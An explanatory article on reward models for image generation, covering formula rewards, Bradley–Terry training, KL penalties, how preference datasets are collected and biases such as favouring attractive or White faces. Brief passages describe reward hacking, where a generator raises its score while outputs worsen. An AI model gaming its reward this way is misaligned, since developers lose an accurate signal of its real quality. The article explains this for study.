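# Reward Models for Image and Text Generation: How They Learn Human Judgements and Help Train Their Successors

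## What is a reward model for?

A reward model is a machine learning model that predicts, usually as a single number, how people would judge another model's output. Developers use one when they want to improve a system that produces images or text but cannot write down a rule for what makes a good result. They ask people to judge a limited set of outputs, train the reward model to predict those judgements, and then use it to score the many more outputs the system produces during further training. This further training is usually a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system shifts towards outputs that earn a higher reward. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, describe reward models as a core component of modern text-to-image systems.

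### What a formula can check

Suppose someone asks for a picture of "two red cups left of a blue book, in watercolour". Parts of this request are easy to score with a formula. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores object counts with $r = 1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number an object detector finds in the picture. Two cups score 1 and three cups score 0.5. For prompts about colour or position, the rule gives part of the reward for the right count and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

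The detector comes from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a test built for simple prompts such as "a photo of a red car". The program draws a box around each object and compares the centres of the boxes to decide what is left of what. To identify the colour, it cuts out each object and passes it to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. On 1,200 images, the program agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88%).

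Watercolour is harder to check. Ghosh and colleagues found that the detector does worse on simple artistic renderings, which look unlike the photographs it was trained on, and that objects with holes, such as a cup with a handle, can mislead the colour check. Photographs cause trouble too. An audit in *EPIC* (2026) found disagreements with the GenEval checker on counting, position and colour, including a case where the checker found only three of four requested microwaves. Even a perfect detector would miss most of what the user cares about, such as whether the paint looks like paint and whether the composition is pleasant or the cups are jammed into a corner. The user listed none of these qualities and probably could not list them all.

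Older automatic measures are poor substitutes for human judgement. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. It ignores the prompt, so it is a poor guide to whether an image shows what the user asked for, such as two red cups. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranked six image generators by human preference and found almost no relation between that ranking and the FID ranking, with a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order. The figure is rough because it covers only six generators and the two rankings used different prompts.

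Explicit checks remain useful alongside a reward model. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single signal covers the full range of human preference. They combine yes-or-no questions about each prompt with a reward model, which is meant to capture the preferences that nobody managed to put into a question.

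### Generators and vision-language models

The generator is the model that developers want to improve, and reinforcement learning papers call it the policy. A text-to-image generator turns a prompt into a picture. Most current ones start from random noise and remove it in small steps, with the prompt guiding each step, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator that Liu and colleagues trained, takes 40 steps by default.

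Developers first train such a generator on a very large number of captioned images, mostly from the web. It learns which pictures tend to go with which words, but it doesn't get a good sense of what users want because, as Xu and colleagues note, this data is noisy and differs from the prompts that users type. Different starting noise leads to a different picture for the same prompt, so developers can produce several attempts at the cups and the book and ask a person which is best.

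A vision-language model (VLM) reads images and text and writes text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. A VLM can be the generator, when developers want better answers about images. Most reward models built recently also start out as VLMs. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained one that takes a caption and two images and writes which image is better. Ban and colleagues instead attached a small output layer to a VLM, so that it returns a number for one image and its prompt.

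A VLM can recognise two red cups in a picture without being good at predicting which picture of them people will like, so reward models are trained on human judgements. Su and colleagues tested an ordinary VLM by asking it whether an image was a good image of the prompt and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The VLM did well on tests of what was in the picture, but when it had to predict which of two generated images people had preferred, it was right only 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model that started from the same VLM and learned from human preferences reached 66.8%, so it was still wrong about a third of the time.

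### The three steps

Developers first collect human judgements, usually as preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. In the app behind *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a user writes a prompt, receives two images and picks one, and a new image then replaces the one rejected. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, the generator produces new images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce the kinds of image that score highly.

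An early example used prompts very close to the cups and the book. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated about 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "Two green dogs on the table", and had people mark each image as good or bad. They used single labels rather than pairs because the prompts were simple enough to have a fairly clear right answer, and they expected rankings to work better for artistic requests. People accepted 70% of the images for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts. The reward model took CLIP's numerical representations of the image and the prompt and learned to return a number near 1 for a good image and near 0 for a bad one. Lee and colleagues then trained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with higher scores. By human ratings, the match between image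 and prompt improved by up to 47%, but image quality fell slightly.

Lee and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later because it takes a lot of tuning, but it has since become common. During training, the generator produces outputs, called rollouts, for the reward model to score. Liu and colleagues produced 24 rollouts for each prompt and compared each score with the average of the 24, so that training favoured the better attempts.

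### Why people can't do the scoring

The main reason for having a reward model is that training produces too many rollouts for people to score. At 24 images per prompt, a single pass through 10,000 prompts yields 240,000 images. Scoring them by hand at four seconds each would take about 267 hours of work, and training would have to stop and wait. The labels would also go out of date, because the generator has changed by the next pass and makes different images. By comparison, Xu and colleagues needed two months to collect 136,892 compared pairs, using trained annotators and inspectors who double-checked the work.

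Christiano, Leike and colleagues faced the same problem with simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They judged direct human scoring too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the researchers estimated that the method reduced the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand overall.

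However, the reward model has to score many outputs that no person looks at, so nobody directly sees when it gets one wrong.

### Keeping the generator near its starting point

A reward model is most reliable on outputs that resemble the ones people judged. If training carries the generator far away from those, the score may keep rising while the pictures get worse, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from where it started. Su and colleagues write the goal as:

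$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\phi}(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\,|\,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is an image from the generator $p_{\theta}$, and $r_{\phi}(x,c)$ is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score over many prompts and images. The reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically the generator before this round of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, we take images from the new generator, work out how much more likely each one is than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. If the two generators are identical, the penalty is zero. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this distance is penalised. With $\beta$ at 0.04, an image that has become ten times as likely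 as before has about 0.09 subtracted from its score.

The probability of a whole image is hard to compute in practice, so Liu and colleagues calculate the penalty at each step of noise removal, using the squared difference between the directions in which the two models would move the image.

They also trained generators with and without the penalty. When the reward was a formula for objects, colours and positions, both versions raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%. An automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic data, automatic measures of quality held up without the penalty, but variety collapsed, and different starting noise led to nearly the same picture in a single style. The penalty prevented this too, though training took longer. The quality scores come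 from other models rather than people, so they may miss some damage. Even so, the first comparison is good evidence that the penalty protects image quality, because both generators reached the same accuracy and only one kept its quality.

### Where the method comes from

Christiano and colleagues studied tasks that people can recognise when done but cannot easily specify or demonstrate. Annotators watched pairs of video clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip. The researchers fitted the reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of choosing one clip over the other to the difference between their scores. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips.

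The same experiments showed that the timing of the comparisons matters. When people made all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made for very long rallies. Its play had moved away from the behaviour covered by the reward model's training data. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

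Other researchers then applied the approach to language models, at first for tasks such as summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train versions of GPT-3, with a KL penalty on every token (a word or piece of a word). People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also described the process as a loop in which annotators compare outputs of the current best model, those comparisons train a new reward model, and the new reward model trains the next generator. Most of their comparisons, however, came from models that had not yet been trained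 with reinforcement learning.

Image reward models followed in 2023, with the work by Lee and colleagues, ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS). Xu and colleagues call ImageReward the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), PickScore was trained on more than 500,000 images with users' choices, and the second version of HPS on 798,000 choices over 433,000 pairs. The datasets have kept growing, and Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of competing models. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count over 200 papers since mid-2025 in the line of research that Flow-GRPO started.

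### From a requirement to the next reward model

A user has a requirement, and an annotator judges whether an output meets it. The reward model learns from many such judgements to score outputs, and its scores help train the generator. The new generator's outputs and their scores then help to build the next reward model. The requirement can be lost at any of these steps.

The annotator is often not the user who wrote the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had to guess what the user meant from the prompt alone. If a prompt asks for a watercolour of exactly two red cups to the left of a blue book, an annotator might have to choose between a picture that has the right objects in the right places but looks like a photograph, and a lovely watercolour with three cups. Either choice is defensible, but the preference pair doesn't record the reason for it.

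If the prettier picture wins most comparisons and the number of cups decides only a few, a reward model can predict most choices correctly without counting anything. Ban and colleagues describe preference scores as largely insensitive to requirements that rarely decide a vote. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) raises the related problem that one number has to represent many different preferences. A middling score could mean a beautiful picture with the wrong number of cups or a dull picture with the right number.

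Training then shifts the generator towards whatever raises the score. If richer colours raise the score more easily than the correct number of objects does, training may well produce richer colours. The KL penalty limits how far the generator can move from the original model, but it treats a change that the user would welcome the same way as one that only raises the score.

The result also affects the next reward model. Its training pairs may come from the new generator, and if that generator nearly always paints three cups, the annotators will hardly ever see a picture with two. Even careful annotators' choices will then contain almost no information about counting. Developers can also use the old reward model instead of annotators to choose the better picture in each pair. Researchers call these choices pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues built preference pairs in this way to train generators,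 and the same kind of pair can train a reward model. If the number of cups didn't affect the old reward model's scores, it won't affect the pseudo-labels either, and the new reward model will learn from them as if a person had decided that the number didn't matter.

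## How are human judgements collected, and whose are they?

A reward model can only learn what its labels record. Developers choose who judges the images, which images those people see and what question they answer. These choices determine whether the labels record a detail such as the number of cups in an image.

### What a label records

The most common label is a choice between two images for the same prompt. Choosing is quick, and annotators don't have to agree on what a score of 6 out of 7 means. But the label records only which image was chosen. If the prompt asked for a watercolour of two cups and the annotator chose one with three, the label doesn't show whether they noticed the extra cup or hesitated over the choice.

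A ranking gives more comparisons per task. For ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt. Xu and colleagues then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine images without ties gives 36 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because a mistake about one image, such as overlooking an object in it, can affect all eight pairs that contain that image.

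People can also rate one image at a time, sometimes for several qualities separately. The ImageRewardDB annotators rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the images. Such ratings could show that the three-cup watercolour lost points for its match with the prompt but not for its fidelity. However, Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on the rankings, so the ratings could only influence it by making annotators think about each quality before they ranked the images.

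Ratings also help when two images fail in unrelated ways. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organisations judged how well generated images portrayed their communities. They found it hard to compare images with different faults, so they rated each image from 1 to 5 instead.

Liang, He and colleagues collected more specific judgements for *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Their dataset, RichHF-18K, contains about 18,000 generated images. Annotators marked where each image looked wrong or didn't match the prompt, and which words of the prompt it had missed. If the prompt asked for two cups and the image showed three, an annotator could mark the extra cup and the word "two", which shows a model exactly what went wrong. This takes more work per image than picking the preferred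 image.

Other labels come from people using a live service. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produces four images for each prompt, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected the ones that users selected. The Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used are also users' choices. These users wrote the prompts themselves, so they know what they meant. But nobody trains them or checks their answers, and each choice comes from one person.

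### Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB

Pick-a-Pic, a dataset from 2023, asked users rather than hired annotators to judge images for their own prompts. The instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer," according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). Open collection can let in harmful material, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

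For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues took 8,878 prompts written by other people and recruited annotators through a professional data annotation company. Most of the annotators had at least a college-level education. They worked from a document that set out what to do when qualities such as accuracy and beauty conflicted, so their choices in those cases partly reflect the researchers' rules.

HPDv2, the dataset behind the second Human Preference Score, also relied on annotators. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, the annotators ranked images by both quality and match with the prompt, and quality took precedence. If a prompt asked for two cups, an annotator who followed that instruction would probably rank a lovely watercolour of three cups above a dull one of two.

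| Dataset | Who judged | Main task | Compared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | App users, on their own prompts | Pick one of two images | 584,000 |
| ImageRewardDB | Trained annotators | Rate, then rank, four to nine images | 137,000 |
| HPDv2 | Annotators | Rank groups of images | 798,000 |
| HPDv3 | Annotators who passed a test, plus Midjourney users | Pick one of two images, or one of four | 1.17 million |

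The pair counts come from Ma and colleagues, who also trained a reward model of the same design on each dataset. The model trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic's test set, while those trained on ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 each predicted 64.4%. On ImageRewardDB's test set, the model trained on ImageRewardDB did best. These differences partly reflect the datasets' different prompts and images, but "human preference" also doesn't mean quite the same thing in each dataset.

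### How Ma and colleagues built HPDv3

HPDv2 contained no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0 and no high-quality photographs to show how good an image could be. Ma and colleagues filled these gaps in HPDv3. They ran newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, on HPDv2's prompts. They also selected 57,759 photographs from about 5 million on the web, captioned them with VLMs, and generated images from the captions so that annotators could compare generated images with real ones. They added 331,955 Midjourney images with the users' selections.

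Aesthetic preferences shaped the data before any annotator saw it, because the researchers scored the photographs with an automatic aesthetic model and kept roughly the top tenth in each category. According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, they trained their own model because a widely available one strongly favoured oil paintings.

To qualify, annotators had to pass a test based on the judgements of twenty professional artists. The artists first judged 600 pairs of images, agreeing with one another about 80% of the time. Each candidate then saw 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16. Someone who guessed would pass less than 1% of the time, so the test is good at keeping out careless people, but it also selects for people who share the artists' taste. A careful person who agrees with the artists on 90% of pairs would pass about 96% of the time, compared with about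 24% for one who agrees on 70%.

Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how well the image matched the text. Their judgements and the Midjourney selections together produced 1.17 million comparisons.

Ma and colleagues required 90% agreement among annotators for an annotation to count as reliable. They applied a separate 95% threshold to a confidence score for each pair when choosing annotated pairs to train HPSv3, the reward model that goes with the dataset. The confidence score isn't simply the share of votes. In one sample record, eight of nine annotators (89%) gave the same answer, but the confidence was 0.98. The score may take account of how reliable each annotator is, since the records also list a "capability score" for some of them.

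Average agreement was 76.5% in HPDv3, compared with 59.9% in HPDv2. Because the HPDv3 average is well below 90%, it presumably includes pairs that missed that threshold. Ma and colleagues see the rise as evidence that the dataset was better constructed, and the entry test probably did help. However, the images may also have made agreement easier. HPDv3 includes photographs and images from recent generators alongside images from much older systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.1, and most people will agree about a pair when the gap in quality is that large.

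### What disappears along with disagreement

Some of what a strict threshold removes is noise, because people misclick, rush or have no real preference. In the two sample records in the HPSv3 supplement, annotators took about six seconds on average in one and ten in the other, and the fastest answer took less than one second. Even people who know the subject well don't rate exactly the same way twice. For *Community Scorers*, the representative of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated some images twice. The agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

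But an agreement threshold also removes pairs on which people really differ. Suppose ten annotators judge each pair, and developers keep a pair only if at least nine give the same answer. A pair on which 95% of all people would agree has about a 91% chance of being kept, while a pair that splits people 60 to 40 has about a 5% chance.

The cups and the book could easily produce such a split, because some people care more about the count and others about the painting. In the surviving pairs, one image will tend to be both more accurate and better looking. A reward model trained on them learns that both qualities are good, but learns little about which should take priority when they conflict.

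There is some direct evidence that annotators' disagreements are not all mistakes. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests whether images meet cultural expectations, collected written reasons along with ratings. In a few cases, annotators found different faults in the same image, and one saw a misrepresentation where another did not. For a prompt about Brazilian families sharing a fish meal on Good Friday, one annotator objected that Brazilians don't eat fish the way the image showed. Someone who had never seen such a meal might well have accepted the image.

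Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with 15 people rating each image, and trained a reward model called PAMELA to predict the rating a particular person would give. They looked only at pairs of images on which two people had opposite preferences. A model that predicts the same ratings for everyone is right exactly half the time on these pairs. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people whose earlier ratings were in its training data, and 55.2% of the time for new people. These figures are modest, but knowing who was judging wouldn't have helped if the disagreements were pure noise.

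Researchers who work on text have raised the same concern. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that language models trained on merged labels earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the annotators agreed. It calls for datasets to include each annotator's answer. HelpSteer2, a text dataset, originally gave only the average of five people's scores but now includes each person's score.

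### Whose taste the scores carry

Nearly 89% of HPDv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. The supplement presents this as an advantage because it helps the dataset capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". The annotators' ages may also affect which images the reward model scores highly. When Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA to steer images towards the tastes of different age groups, the images for younger people had consistently more saturated colours. They showed this with example images and did not measure it, so the result only suggests that young annotators would favour strong colours.

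Mannering and colleagues studied a more specific preference, for attractive faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the images came from AI, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and then everyone rated how attractive each face was. The researchers compared only the real photographs in each set, which should not have differed in generation quality. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both instructions, though the effect was smaller when the question was about fidelity. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

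The same preference appears in reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face images along 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, and measured how the scores changed. For four of the five reward models they tested, including PickScore and HPSv3, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward the correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when the caption described the image in detail. They suggest this may be because ImageReward's instructions to annotators put less weight on personal taste. That's plausible given the result with people, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its images and its underlying model.

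This preference can override what the user asks for. Mannering and colleagues requested "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. With the second Human Preference Score as the reward, the average attractiveness of faces from one generator, as predicted by another model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple correction removed most of the link between attractiveness and score. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, it reduced the correlation with HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction does not change the human labels, so a new reward model trained on them could learn the same bias.

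Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to look for racial and gender bias. They started with images of people from different groups, using prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the reward score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. Of the images that a classifier had labelled as non-White, 89% became White with the Human Preference Score and 76% with ImageReward. Images of White people nearly always stayed White. When the researchers used PickScore to improve images of people, the share that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

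They also scored sets of images that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. The Human Preference Score and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". The changes are therefore less likely to have come only from ReNO.

It's harder to say how much of this comes from the annotators. CLIP, which wasn't trained on human preferences, also turned 36% of non-White images White. The Human Preference Score is a version of CLIP trained on preferences, so some of its bias may come from CLIP, and the preference data may have added more. The generators and prompts used to make the dataset could also have contributed. The classifier that assigned race was also built on CLIP, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

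### When the user wants an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models can recognise when an image satisfies a request for qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, poor lighting, clashing colours or a miserable face. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include such qualities, then generated one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. They gave the reward models the rewritten prompt and checked which image scored higher. A large VLM judged which image was the right answer, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

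HPSv3 gave the higher score to the right image only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The second Human Preference Score did so 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which several of these reward models started from, reached 91% and 97% without any training on preferences, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. Training on human preferences seems to have made the models worse at this task.

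Guo and colleagues found similar results in a narrower test. They generated happy faces, then edited them to look angry, afraid or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time. For sadness, the figure was 44%. On a scale from roughly 0 to 15, HPSv3 also scored clean generated images an average of 5.9 points higher than deliberately blurred, grainy or badly exposed photographs from a photography site, even though the prompt specified the rough style.

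Guo and colleagues partly blame HPDv3's annotation process, because its entry test and agreement threshold discard unconventional tastes. This fits the results but can't fully explain them, because about 40% of HPSv3's training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and Midjourney and never went through HPDv3's thresholds. It may also matter whether the person judging the images wrote the prompt. The two reward models that did best in the test with rewritten captions, PickScore and the first Human Preference Score, both learned from choices made by users rather than hired annotators. A user who asks for a gloomy picture has a reason to choose the gloomy one, while an annotator may see only an unpleasant image. The models differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

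Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that older reward models, such as ImageReward and PickScore, score richly detailed images too low because the extra detail goes beyond the prompt. In their main test, however, they assumed that images made from more elaborate prompts were better, rather than asking people to compare them.

### Asking for more than one verdict

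One response is to label each quality separately. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) has separate scores for aesthetics, detail and how well the image matches the prompt. VisionReward, another reward model, uses labels for qualities such as lighting and colour and adds them up with fixed weights. Separate labels make it easier to see why an image scored well, and Guo and colleagues used VisionReward's to check which qualities a generator had changed. But they haven't removed the biases. MPS was one of the four models whose scores followed attractiveness most closely, and it picked the right image only 71% of the time in the test with rewritten captions. Fixed weights also can't adjust to a user who wants bad lighting.

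*DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lets the criteria change with the prompt. An annotator looked at a prompt and two images and proposed five criteria, such as how readable the text was on a poster. Other annotators then added, removed or edited criteria until three annotators in a row were satisfied. Annotators next chose the better image under each criterion and overall, and the researchers kept a label if more than 70% agreed. This produced 94,572 labelled criteria for 23,378 image pairs. The reward model first learned to write suitable criteria, then to compare images under a given criterion.

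The researchers held out 822 pairs for testing and used 262 of them to test choices under a single criterion. DyCoRM matched people's choices on 69.7% of those 262 pairs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5 and 51.1% for HPSv3. The comparison isn't entirely fair to HPSv3, which wasn't built to take criteria and had them added to its prompt. In about a third of the full test set, the better image changed with the criterion, so a single fixed score can't match both choices. On older datasets that record only an overall choice, DyCoRM and HPSv3 performed almost equally, so most of the benefit seems to come from labels for each criterion. Because GPT-4o wrote the prompts, these criteria are still the annotators' guesses about what a user would want.

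*Community Scorers* gives each community its own reward model. One representative from each of three organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, first worked with members to agree on how they wanted to appear in images, then rated up to 300 generated images. On new images, the second Human Preference Score had almost no relation to the representatives' ratings, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.17. The communities' own models reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. They did better than every existing measure in the comparison, but their lead over the best of these was too small to be statistically reliable with so few images. The earlier discussions with members were important because one person's ratings stood for a whole community.

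Personalised reward models apply the same idea to individuals. PAMELA predicted which of two images a person outside its training data would rate higher, using 15 of that person's ratings of other images and details such as age and nationality. It was right 66.3% of the time, slightly better than HPSv3's 64.3%. Many of the mistakes involved images that the person had rated almost equally, and accuracy rose to nearly 80% when Maerten and colleagues left out such pairs.

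They also used reward models to choose between rewritten versions of a prompt, then asked people to compare the resulting images. People preferred images tailored to their own taste over images tailored to someone else's, but only slightly, equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons. Both did better than the original images. Images chosen with HPSv3 did worse than the originals, so the benefit can't have come simply from rewriting the prompt.

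Other methods need less data about each person. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that infers a user's criteria from a few past choices and outputs them as text before comparing new images. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) combines several existing scores and learns how to weight them for each user. For users from Pick-a-Pic, this predicted choices better than the best single score. However, it can only use what the existing scores measure. If none of them depends on the number of cups, reweighting them won't help the user who asked for exactly two.

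## How does a judgement become a score?

Most preference labels record which of two images a person chose, but training a generator usually requires a number for each image. To learn scores from choices, developers use a formula that turns the scores of two images into the probability that a person would choose each one. They then adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices likely.

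### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each image a strength of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the image's score, and sets the chance that image A beats image B to A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is shorthand for that second fraction. The chance is 0.5 when the scores are equal and moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap widens.

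Training looks for scores that give the recorded choices the highest probability. For each pair, it reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the person made:

$$L=-\log \sigma(r_w-r_l)=\log\left(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}\right)$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the chosen image and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one. The papers on PickScore and the second Human Preference Score describe their loss as a KL divergence between the label and the prediction. Ma and colleagues show that this reduces to the same formula.

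Suppose an annotator compares two pictures of the cups and the book and chooses the one with two cups. The reward model gives that picture a score of 1.2 and the three-cup picture 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance of this choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Raising the first score or lowering the second reduces the loss, and the gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If training could move each score directly by that amount, the scores would become 1.51 and 0.09, the predicted chance would rise to 0.81, and the loss would fall to 0.22.

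Training on a pair changes the reward model's weights, so the scores of other images change too. This is how the model learns anything general from a pair, but it may learn the wrong thing. If the two-cup picture was also brighter, the same training step may raise the scores of other bright pictures.

If the annotator had chosen the three-cup picture instead, the loss would have been 1.17 and the pull on each score 0.69, more than twice as strong. Surprising labels therefore have the most influence, which helps when the reward model is wrong and hurts when the annotator misclicked.

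### What the score leaves out

Adding 5 to the score of every picture of the cups and the book wouldn't change the gaps between the scores, so the loss would stay the same. The labels therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If a watercolour of cups scores 1.2 and a portrait of a dog scores 0.9, that doesn't show that the watercolour is better, because nobody compared the two. The reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the offsets between prompts are unlikely to be random, but the labels can't be used to check them.

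The shift doesn't affect comparisons between images for the same prompt, but it can distort comparisons across prompts. Ma and colleagues published average HPSv3 scores for 11 generators in 12 categories of prompt. One generator, Kolors, averaged 11.79 for characters and 9.87 for design. These two figures don't establish that Kolors is better at characters than at design. It's reasonable, though, to compare Kolors with another generator on the same prompts, since any shift affects both equally.

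The score also can't show whether people disagree. Suppose 100 people compare a dull picture of two cups with a lovely one of three, and 70 choose the lovely one. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a gap of 0.85 between the pictures' scores, the logarithm of 70/30. This result could mean that everyone has the same mild preference and would choose the lovely picture seven times in ten, or that 70 people would always choose it and the other 30, who care about the count, never would. In both cases the gap is 0.85 and a generator trained on the score will move towards the lovely picture, even though in the second case 30 people would always reject it. To tell the cases apart, developers need to know who made each choice, as Maerten and colleagues did when they trained PAMELA.

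Some disagreements don't fit any set of scores. If three equal groups of people rank three pictures differently, majorities of two to one can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three pictures the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

### Scores with a spread

Annotators make mistakes, and the usual loss has no way to treat some scores as less certain than others. HPSv3 therefore predicts a bell curve (a Gaussian) for each image, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, instead of a single score. The predicted chance of a choice becomes an average over all the scores that the two curves allow:

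$$P(x_1 \succ x_2)=\iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1\,|\,\mu_1,s_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2\,|\,\mu_2,s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

The loss is still the negative logarithm of this probability. With means of 1.2 and 0.4 and almost no spread, the probability is 0.69, as before. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 0.60.

The spread reduces the effect of a doubtful label. Suppose the chosen image has a mean score 3 points below the rejected one, perhaps because the annotator clicked on the wrong picture. Without spread, the loss is about 3.0 and the label has a strong effect on both scores. With a standard deviation of 2 for each image, the loss is about 1.7 and the effect on the means is less than half as strong. Training can therefore respond to contradictory labels by widening the curves instead of moving the means a long way. It can't widen every curve, because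 that would raise the loss on the pairs where the labels agree with the scores.

But you can't tell from a wide curve why the labels conflict. Careless annotators, two nearly identical pictures and two groups with opposite tastes can all produce one, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

Ma and colleagues trained the same VLM with the plain loss and with the new one. The new loss raised accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set from 70.6% to 72.8%, but by less than one point on each of the other three test sets. A larger gain on Pick-a-Pic would make sense, since each of its labels comes from a single user and nobody else checked it. However, *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports only 65.1% for the released HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, so the one sizeable gain depends on a figure that a second team didn't reproduce.

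The choice of underlying model made a much bigger difference. In the same experiments, accuracy on HPDv3 was 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with a VLM of 2 billion parameters and 76.9% with one of 7 billion.

### From CLIP to vision-language models

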